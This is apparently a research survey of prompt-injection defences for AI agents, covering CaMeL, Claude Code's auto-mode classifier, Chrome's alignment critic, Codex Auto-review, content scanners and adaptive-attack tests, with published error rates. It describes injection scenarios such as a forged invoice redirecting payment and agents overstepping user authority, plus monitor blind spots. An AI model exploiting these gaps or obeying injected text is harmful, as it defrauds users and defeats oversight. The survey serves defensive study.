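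Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as variable 1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize variable 1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as variable 2, and the privileged model sends a command to display variable 2. The privileged model manages the whole task without reading the email or the summary.

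Willison's one exception is that the quarantined model may return an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list. An attacker might still cause the wrong answer, but could not pass instructions to the controller.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. Users can also paste hostile text into their own requests.

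Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere pointed out another flaw, which Willison accepted in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and hostile text in the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then sends the document, as the user asked, but to the attacker. The invoice agent has the same problem, because the bookkeeper wants it to make payments and the account number comes from the stranger.

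### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

The researchers' solution was CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which doesn't rely on a model's ability to tell instructions from data. Florian Tramèr, one of its designers, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become better at this but are "still very, very far from being reliable".

In the design described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the call itself,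 its arguments and their tags.

Suppose the firm's policy is that payments may go only to accounts that came from the vendor record or the bookkeeper.

| Step in the plan | What carries it out | Where the tag says the result came from |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the email and its attachment | The interpreter | The stranger's email |
| Extract the amount and account number | The quarantined model | The stranger's email |
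| Pay that amount to that account | The interpreter, if the policy allows it | No result, because the policy denies the call |

The stranger may control the quarantined model completely and still change only the values it returns. The quarantined model cannot remove the tags, because the interpreter sets them. Copying or reformatting the account number doesn't help either. In CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, sources have a fixed order:

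trusted < user < untrusted < output of the quarantined model

A value calculated from several others inherits the highest tag among them, so mixing the stranger's number with trusted data leaves it untrusted.

CaMeL checks each call as it comes up. CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before the agent starts, for example to confirm that the agent will get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan breaks a rule, the software shows the privileged model how and asks for a new plan. One sample rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any payment that uses a recipient or an amount from untrusted data. This rule is sensible for many agents, but it would stop the bookkeeper's agent from paying any emailed bill, because the amount comes from the bill.

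The strongest guarantee is that untrusted text cannot add a step to the agent's plan, though it may affect which of the plan's existing branches runs. The values passed to the plan's steps are safe only as far as the policies protect them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that policies are hard to write for agents that operate a screen, because a click has no fixed meaning. The same click might log in to a site or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

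The guarantee also covers only one agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the guarantee can fail when agents delegate to one another, because one agent's untrusted data can become part of the next agent's trusted request. They fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix.

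*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that refused requests can leak private data if an outsider sees their details, but not if the outsider sees only the name of the refused tool.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers have measured CaMeL mostly on AgentDojo, a test in which agents do jobs such as sending messages while some of the tool results contain injections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports an early figure of 67 per cent of tasks completed. Later tests by other groups found lower rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the system the paper introduces. That comparison may be a little unfair to CaMeL, because the researchers had to run it through an adapter. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half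 of the harmless tasks.

The policies account for much of the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on. It also describes a similar system whose score on 21 tasks fell from 15 to 8 when its makers switched the policies on. They observed that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Paying a new supplier is one such task. The account number has to come from the supplier, so the policy must either treat it as trusted or block the payment.

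The usual solution is to ask the user, but people who get constant approval requests start agreeing without reading them. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, and Tallam and Miller expect this to produce duplicated and inconsistent rules in firms with hundreds of tools. They suggest reserving the full checks for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the firm, such as payments.

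Other tasks fail because the agent has to plan before it reads anything. If the bookkeeper asks it to follow a supplier's emailed instructions for joining a payment portal, the privileged model cannot plan the steps, because they are in the email. Screen-operating agents have a milder version of this problem, since they can't tell in advance what will appear. For these agents, Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write plans with many fallbacks. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. The agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

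### How Claude Code's auto mode judges an action

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read untrusted content and change its plan in response. A separate model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, judges the agent's actions without receiving that content. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates auto mode's launch to March 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users had been approving 93 per cent of the actions that Claude Code asked about, and some had switched the questions off.

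An action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. It allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later. It also follows the user's own permission rules, but suspends any that would let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. For the remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests, Claude Code prepares a shortened transcript. It keeps the user's messages and the executable part of each tool call. It removes the agent's prose, the agent's descriptions of its calls and all tool results.
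3. The classifier's first stage reads this transcript and answers in a single token whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs.
4. If it answers yes, the second stage reads the same input, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision.
5. Claude Code tells the agent why it blocked an action, so that the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

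The classifier's instructions include more than twenty kinds of action to block, some exceptions and a description of the systems the user trusts. The classifier must judge what a command would do, so if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the program. It must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one incident, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block that, because the user never identified the job and it might have belonged to someone else.

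Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that it cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool results because hostile text enters through them. It argues that the classifier rarely needs the tool results. For example, if a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address, sending them is wrong whatever the file contained. A separate scan of incoming content tries to warn the agent before it obeys such a file.

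In auto mode, when one agent gives another a task, the second agent's classifier receives that task as if a user had written it. The first agent's classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent receives it, while it can still compare the task with what the real user asked for. Another check reviews the second agent's actions when it finishes, but can only add a warning to the results.

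### The published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: real actions supplied by employees, 52 overeager actions, and 1,000 Anthropic-generated attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. In each overeager action, the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
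|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. It cannot catch anything the first stage missed, because it never receives it. If f₁ and m₁ are the first stage's false-positive and false-negative rates, and f₂ and m₂ are the second stage's rates on the actions it receives, then

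overall false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

overall false-negative rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

Based on the published figures, f₂ is about 5 per cent, so the second stage clears about 95 per cent of the false alarms. m₂ is about 4 per cent for data leaks and about 11 per cent for overeager actions.

This tradeoff makes sense for a programmer who wants the agent to work alone for hours. In a session with 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17, close to the limit at which Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Both stages together would wrongly block about one. For payments, where a false alarm does little harm and a missed fraud does a lot, an operator might prefer the first stage alone.

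The 17 per cent miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but accepted apparent approval without checking whether it covered the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

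Anthropic has since required the classifier to block any attempt to send code or secrets to an outsider, even if the user asks for it in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can permit other dangerous actions only by naming the specific thing that makes them dangerous. For example, permission to overwrite history doesn't count unless the user also names the branch (the line of work within the project).

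Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully. In a later study, however, paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

None of the three test sets measures resistance to untrusted text. The overeager actions came from an agent trying too hard to help, and the leaks tested whether the classifier could recognise a harmful command. Trajectory Labs later tested auto mode against prompt injections.

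### Fuller and barer transcripts

The classifier got worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic also showed it the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the decision with its own account of events. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

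Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, but the first result suggests that hiding tool results doesn't have to make a monitor less accurate. This may not hold for invoices, because the classifier can judge whether an action is overeager mainly from the user's messages, but it never receives the documents it would need to tell whether a bill is fraudulent.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

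Google uses a similar monitor for the agent in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) says that CaMeL and the two-model design partly inspired it. The agent's main model reads web pages and proposes an action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, it sends the reason to the main model. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

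The Critic judges one action at a time, so Google added limits on which websites the agent may use during a task. The browser identifies each site by its origin, roughly its web address without the page name. In the full design, the agent may read from one set of origins and click or type only on another. If the user asks it to collect a recipe's ingredients from one site and order them from another, it should have no access to the user's bank. Another model decides which origins suit the task, again without reading untrusted web content.

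When Parker wrote in December 2025, Chrome used a simpler first version that tracked only the origins on which the agent could act. It also restricted web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry stolen data. The agent had to ask the user before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and was meant to ask before completing a purchase.

These limits work even if the Critic makes a mistake, but they would do little against the stranger's invoice. The bank is relevant to the bookkeeper's task, so the agent would need permission to use it. Asking the user for confirmation would matter more.

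Parker says that Google attacks the system with automatically generated websites and judges each change by the attacks' success rate. The post does not give that rate, the Critic's false-positive or false-negative rate, or how often the origin limits stop a legitimate task. Its only security figure is a reward of up to $20,000 for outsiders who demonstrate a serious breach. Google Cloud has since claimed that the Critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly", which is a claim about speed, not accuracy. The design is plausible, but there is much less public evidence for it than for auto mode.

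### What the monitor cannot check

A monitor that never receives tool results cannot check where a value came from. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that acts on a job called "abc123" when the user never mentioned that name. The agent may have found the name in a reliable list or made it up, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding tool results helps the classifier resist injection.

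Hiding untrusted content from the monitor hurts its accuracy more when it checks invoice payments. If a real plumber and a thief each send the bookkeeper a bill for $900, the monitor's input differs only in the payee's name and account number, and neither shows which bill is genuine. Xu's limit implies that even a perfect model could do little better than guess, so the operator has to choose between blocking all new payees and letting them all through.

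CaMeL shows that a policy can check where data came from without reading the stranger's text. The interpreter tags the account number as coming from an email, and the policy receives that tag. The tag distinguishes a number the bookkeeper typed from one a stranger supplied, though it can't establish whether the bill is genuine.

Hostile text can also reach the monitor inside the action. A payment includes a payee's name, and a command may contain a whole program. The monitor has to read these because they may be what makes the action dangerous, but the agent may have copied them from the stranger's text. Accordingly, Anthropic says that hostile content cannot manipulate the classifier "directly", and Parker uses the same word about the Critic.

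The stranger has much less opportunity to influence the monitor this way than if the monitor read the whole email. They must first get the agent to propose an action containing the text, and the monitor then judges that text as part of the action. An argument for approving a payment would look odd in the field for a payee's name. In Zanolini's tests, hostile text meant to sway monitors was in the agent's written justification, which auto mode removes.

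Untrusted content can also get in through the user's messages, as Willison warned in 2023. If the bookkeeper pastes the stranger's email into a request, auto mode passes it to the classifier as the user's own words. Tallam and Miller raise the same objection to CaMeL, which trusts the user's first message completely, and suggest screening that message for signs of an attack.

### Restoring context

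The same command can be safe in one setting and harmful in another. Sending code to a private repository (a store for a project's files) is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. Deleting changes is harmless if someone has saved them elsewhere. The original classifier often lacked such facts, and Anthropic has since supplied more of them, including in the update that Apollo Research tested. Most of the added facts come from sources other than the tool results.

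| Context | How the classifier gets it | What an outsider might affect |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the project has unsaved changes | Claude Code runs the check itself before a command that could destroy them | Whether changed files exist |
| Which repositories belong to the project | Claude Code uses the list in place when the session starts | The list, but only before the session |
| Whether a repository is public | From its host and name, or from evidence in the user's messages or the agent's commands | The name of a repository the outsider owns |
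| Which other systems the user trusts | From the user's or organisation's settings | Nothing, through the project's own settings files |
| The project's written instructions | From CLAUDE.md, a file that the agent also reads | Any of the text, for someone who can change the file |
| Notes about a tool result | From a program that the user has attached to Claude Code | Any text that the program copies from the result |

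The check for unsaved changes gives an attacker very little influence because it reports only whether certain kinds of change exist. Anthropic has it include new files even when the project's settings would hide them. Like the fixed list of answers in Willison's design, its result can be wrong but cannot contain an attacker's argument. Fixing the list of repositories at the start prevents a hijacked agent from adding an attacker's repository and then treating it as trusted.

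A repository's visibility is less certain. The classifier treats a repository as private unless it has evidence that it is public. Anthropic says that if the agent runs a command to check, the answer is a tool result, so it doesn't reach the classifier in the requests that Claude Code itself sends. Leaving out tool results to block hostile text therefore also removes this evidence. The classifier could mistake a public repository with an ordinary name for a private one, even with no attacker involved. Separate rules limit the damage, since the classifier is supposed to block secrets and personal data from entering even a private repository.

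An outsider could have the most influence through CLAUDE.md, because it is free text that affects both the agent and the classifier. Anthropic ignores classifier settings stored in a project because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions, and the same concern applies to CLAUDE.md. An outsider would have to get a change into the user's project or persuade the user to open a project the outsider had written. Even then, the ban on sending data to outsiders should hold because no exception can override it, but the classifier still has to identify which actions the ban covers.

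A program like the one Zanolini added could supply similar context for invoices by reporting to the monitor only whether the account number matches the vendor record.

Auto mode's design is still changing. In many sessions, Claude Code now asks Anthropic's servers to review actions as part of the agent's own model requests, instead of sending separate requests to the classifier. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that the classifier receives no tool results, but this applies to requests that Claude Code sends itself. Users cannot assume from it that the server-side review also excludes tool results.

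## Monitors that read untrusted content

Auto mode's classifier doesn't need to read the stranger's email because it judges the agent's actions. Some monitors must read untrusted text because that text is what they judge. OpenAI also shows untrusted content to a monitor that judges actions. This gives the monitor evidence that auto mode's classifier lacks, but it also lets the stranger write to the monitor directly.

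### Tasks that require reading

A scanner that looks for instructions planted in a web page has to read the page, and a model that reviews code has to read the code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, say that Anthropic's team now aims for the least human review time that doesn't lead to more incidents or more reversed changes. That leaves more of the reading to models.

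Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can review each pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) as soon as someone opens it, and in a public project that person may be a stranger. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex also follows review guidelines in the project's AGENTS.md files, so anyone who can edit those files can influence what it looks for.

After a fraud, an investigator must work out which text misled the agent. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists raw prompt text and tool output among the evidence to check. If the investigator uses a model, that model will read an email that has already misled another one. But the investigation isn't holding up a payment, so the investigator can take time, compare several models and check their conclusions by hand.

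### How Auto-review works

Codex runs in a sandbox, a set of limits enforced by the operating system. It can typically change files only in the current project, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that network access is off by default. Codex has to ask for permission to go beyond these limits.

Until April 2026, users could answer these requests themselves or switch to full access, which removed the limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had instead written a rule allowing every command that began with "python". Auto-review sends the requests to a second model and gives Codex no new permissions.

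In May 2026, the product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, listed the requests that trigger a review:

- commands that need more access than the sandbox allows
- blocked network requests
- changes to files outside the permitted folders
- calls to connected apps that require approval
- visits to new websites in Codex's browser

Actions that the sandbox already permits get no review.

The reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer is itself a Codex agent and can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does.

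In the case of the bookkeeper's invoices, such a reviewer could see that an account number came from the stranger's email, while auto mode's classifier cannot. The reviewer would also read the rest of the email. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer may approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. The reviewer therefore has to distinguish the user's permission from a stranger's claim that the user gave it.

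The reviewer returns a decision and its reasons. After a denial, Codex passes the reasons to the agent and tells it not to seek the same result by another route. The agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. The second limit can catch an agent that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but that approval is only added to the reviewer's context, and the reviewer may deny the action again.

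OpenAI also suggests asking Codex to analyse saved review transcripts before changing the rules. Hostile text in an old transcript could then influence Codex's advice about what the reviewer should allow in future.

### Auto-review's results

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after three, so users faced three interruptions instead of 720.

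Trębacz and colleagues also reported results for separate test sets, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to use little reasoning, as the reviewer. They found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and the user's intentions.

| Test | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | Requests approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic prompt injections in three selected categories | Cases denied | 99.3% |
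| Synthetic prompt injections in all categories | Cases denied | 90.2% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Cases denied | 90.3% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench | Sessions with at least one action denied | 96.1% |

The three selected categories are remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside systems. The full set adds categories such as destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decisions.

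If the researchers were right, some of the misses are labelling mistakes. But they don't say how many, and the gap in miss rates is large. The miss rate is 0.7 per cent in the selected categories and 9.8 per cent overall, so it must be above 9.8 per cent in the added categories. If the added categories made up half of the cases, their miss rate would be about 19 per cent.

The 99.1 per cent figure implies a false-positive rate of about 0.9 per cent, but only if users were right to approve every request. People sometimes approve commands they don't understand, so some of the denials may have been correct. None of the figures covers harm inside the sandbox, except perhaps the MonitoringBench result.

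Automated and human red-teaming found cases where text or circumstances misled the reviewer into allowing commands the user had not approved. Trębacz and colleagues say they are working on fixes but do not expect this kind of system to provide guarantees. They don't report how many red-teaming attempts succeeded, so their results don't show how well the reviewer resists an attacker who has studied it. The 99.3 per cent figure shows only that the reviewer usually stops an agent that has obeyed an injection.

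OpenAI treats the reviewer as one layer of protection. When it runs persistent agents, it combines the reviewer with sandboxing, separate identities for agents and activity records. Its newer always-on agents also go through a separate check before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

### Why one scanner warns and another stops actions

Anthropic's content probe reads tool results, including files, web pages and command output, before the agent does. If the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

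Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees, while the planning model works on the next action. If the classifier flags a page as designed to turn the model against the user's goal, Chrome blocks actions based on that page.

Neither company explains why it rejected the other's approach, but timing probably accounts for much of the difference. Anthropic's probe finishes before the agent reads the content, so the agent can read the warning along with it. Chrome's classifier runs in parallel, so the page may already have influenced the agent's plan by the time the classifier finishes. A warning could come too late at that point, but Chrome can still stop the action.

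The harm done by false alarms matters too. A programmer may need an agent to work on security tests full of text that looks like an attack. An unnecessary warning would be a small nuisance, but blocking the file would stop the work. Chrome has more reason to stop a browser agent, which may be about to buy something or send a message.

Anthropic can also use a milder response because the action classifier still checks what the agent does next. Anthropic added the probe because an injection that hijacks the agent might get a harmful action past that classifier, and an attacker now has to evade both.

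A warning helps only if the agent acts on it, and a model can recognise an attack and still follow it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to classify web pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7 per cent of pages, compared with 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.5.

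That experiment shows why a separate scan can be useful even if the agent's own model could recognise the attack. It doesn't show how much Anthropic's warning helps, because the agents got no warning. Anthropic has not published error rates for the probe alone, and Google has published none for Chrome's classifier. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot flag everything.

### How accurate content scanners are

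Chen and colleagues, from Purdue University and the search company Perplexity, built a test from 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. A detector therefore can't score well just by recognising the topics or websites that attackers favour. Most of the injections came from real websites that a browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026.

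The table gives results for pages in HTML, the code behind a web page. Half of the test pages were clean, so the miss rate follows from the published accuracy and false-positive rate:

miss rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − false-positive rate

| Detector | Injections missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained for the task | 2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21.0% |
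| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 1.4% |

Some general models caught nearly all the injections and others flagged almost no clean pages, but none did both. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector the researchers trained, did both on HTML, though it flagged 7.4 per cent of clean pages in a simpler text format. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading models.

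BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection. The test may also be too easy for all the systems tested. A deployed classifier or a phrase search selected each real page, and three language models then voted on whether it contained an injection, so the test could not include attacks that all of them missed.

Some models refused to give a verdict. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between 25 and 30 per cent of the pages. Counting refusals as flags raised the model's false-positive rate on HTML from 6.5 to 23.6 per cent.

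A low false-positive rate can still produce many interruptions when a scanner checks a page in pieces. *WAInjectBench* (2025) tested a combined detector that wrongly flagged 2.48 per cent of text segments. With an average of 6.7 segments per page, and independent errors, the share of clean pages flagged would be

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 ≈ 15.5%

Ordinary tool results can cause false alarms too. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on harmless output from simulated agent tasks. One detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated" its highest possible injection score. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30 per cent of the harmless results. It would have interrupted 69 per cent of the tasks, because most tasks involve several results and one false alarm is enough to interrupt a task.

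### Ways to harden a reader

Designers can make a reader harder to deceive, or limit the damage when someone deceives it.

| Measure | What it is meant to change | What a deceived reader can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | How readily the reader obeys the text | Everything it could do before |
| Training on attacks | How well the reader recognises attacks | Everything it could do before |
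| Restricting the output | What the reader can pass on | Choose a wrong answer from those allowed |
| Removing tools | What the reader can do itself | Give a wrong verdict that another program acts on |
| Combining models | How many readers an attacker must deceive | Help approve a harmful action or block a harmless one |

#### Marking untrusted text

Chrome uses spotlighting, a set of techniques that direct a model to follow the user and the system over anything on a page. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, 2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 models on 156 attack episodes under each defence. A protective instruction in the prompt reduced the share of attacks the models obeyed from 67 to 65 per cent for the smaller model and from 86 to 55 per cent for the larger. Spotlighting combined with a detector reduced it to 12 per cent for the smaller model and zero for the larger.

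The experiment doesn't separate the effect of spotlighting from that of the detector, and the attacks did not adapt to either. Liu isolated the effect of a label on a detector called Sheltron. Labelling the input as a tool result cut the false alarm rate from 28.6 to 10.6 per cent on one set of agent tasks and from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent on another.

The correct label did not reliably improve detection. When Liu set the threshold to allow a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on the first set, Sheltron caught 20 per cent of injections with the correct label and 30 per cent with a generic one. On the second set, the correct label helped slightly.

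A monitor's instructions can also narrow its job. *AgentWatcher* (2026) tells its monitor that the text is untrusted and that it should only classify it, not answer the user's question. Its rules treat sending the user to an outside source as a sign of injection. But an honest supplier might ask the bookkeeper to download bills from a website, so strict rules can make a monitor flag normal business.

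#### Training on attacks

BrowseSafe-Guard shows how much specialised training can help. Besides teaching it to classify each page, Chen and colleagues penalised it when an attacked page did not score sufficiently above its clean twin:

extra penalty = λ × softplus(m − score of attacked page + score of clean page)

Softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero when its input is well below zero, so the penalty almost disappears once the gap between the scores is well above the target, m. The setting λ controls the penalty's weight.

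Training helps less when new inputs differ in form from the training data. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in one test, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52 per cent of the tool results containing those 53 instructions and 56 per cent of those containing the other nine.

PIGuard's training data included whole emails, tables and code answers from the BIPIA benchmark. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught 95 per cent of new injections in BIPIA but only 2 per cent in the first of two sets of agent tasks. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on inputs like those an agent receives, caught 82 per cent in the first set and 100 per cent in the second. As far as Liu's audit could establish, its developers had used none of the attacks in those tests.

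Of the better detectors, only PIGuard caught more than 39 per cent of BIPIA's injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. All these attacks were fixed in advance, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds on what the detectors would achieve against an attacker who adapts to them. Regular retraining can add new attacks to the training data only after someone has found them.

#### Restricting the output to a fixed form

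The first stage of auto mode's classifier answers with a single token, which is too short to carry an attacker's instructions. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) applies a similar idea to tool results by extracting the data the agent needs into a restricted form. The method works less well when the agent needs free text, such as the body of an email, because the injection may be part of that text.

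For such cases, the method first shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, the software rejects or cleans the text. But a false statement that a supplier has changed banks might not trigger a tool call, so it could pass unchanged.

A fixed answer can still be wrong. Some of Zhao and colleagues' judges accepted most of the near-empty responses. Restricting the output also removes useful explanations. Auto-review's written reasons help Codex find an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials, but a deceived reviewer could pass misleading text to the agent through them.

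#### Removing the reader's tools

A model without tools cannot send money or run commands itself. Some of the malware-analysis models that Check Point Research described could run shell commands. Auto-review's read-only checks are safer, but they still give the reviewer more access than a simple classifier needs.

The restriction has to take effect no later than the first untrusted read. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a "fence" that revokes every tool an injection might use by that point. A stricter version returns the tools only in a fresh session. Revoking a single permission may not be enough if the model can still edit that permission's settings. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the program that decides whether to allow a read never receives the text, so the text cannot influence the decision.

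A monitor without tools still gives a verdict, which may be easier to manipulate than tool use. Chen and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each task, starting with the original injection and revising it after failures. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded on 41 per cent of tasks when it only had to change the model's answer, but on 8 per cent when it had to change something in the surrounding system. These tests used the model as an agent, so the figures may not carry over to a monitor.

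#### Combining different models

Models can catch some of the attacks that others miss. In Liu's tests, Sheltron caught 87 per cent of the injections meant to change how a model answered the user's question, while Qwen2.5-7B, used as a judge, caught 1 per cent. Of the attacks that used code to do active harm, Sheltron caught 16 per cent and Qwen caught 61 per cent. Flagging anything that either model flags would catch more attacks, but it would also produce the false alarms of both.

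Showing one model the same page in several formats can also help. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B caught 74 per cent of injections with its best single format and 88 per cent when an alarm on any of three formats counted as a detection.

Different models can still fail on the same tasks. The automated attacker eventually succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of 1,024 tasks (28 per cent). It wrote separate attacks for each agent, so this doesn't show that one text could deceive all seven. If several monitors must all approve a payment, an attacker would need one text that deceived them all, unless it could show each monitor a different text.

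An ordinary program can restrict a model's tool calls without relying on another model to read the untrusted content. In the experiments reported by Aljumaily, the two Qwen models proposed the attacker's tool call in 64 and 84 per cent of episodes, but a program that limited them to calls suited to the task let through only 1.3 and 7.7 per cent.

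## What test results say about a monitor under attack

Most published tests of monitors use attacks written before the test began. Developers can easily repeat these tests and use them to compare monitors on the same attacks. But a monitor's score on old attacks may not predict well how it will do against an adaptive attacker.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

In an adaptive test, the testers learn how a defence works, design attacks against it and revise them after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences this way. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the original tests of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

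The researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power to find out whether anyone could break each defence, not how much computing power it would take. An attacker with less might give up sooner. They also argue that a thorough test needs human attackers as well as automated ones, since experts still find attacks that automated searches miss. Testing a monitor only on attacks newer than its training data is fairer than mixing old and new attacks at random, but the people who wrote the newer attacks may never have studied that monitor.

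Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, shows how much the results depend on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding tasks and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker on the same tasks, for longer and with more varied attacks. The table gives results with Anthropic's content probe switched on. The probe warns the agent about suspicious tool results.

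| Agent | Older attacker: successful attempts | Older attacker: tasks with a success | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: tasks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

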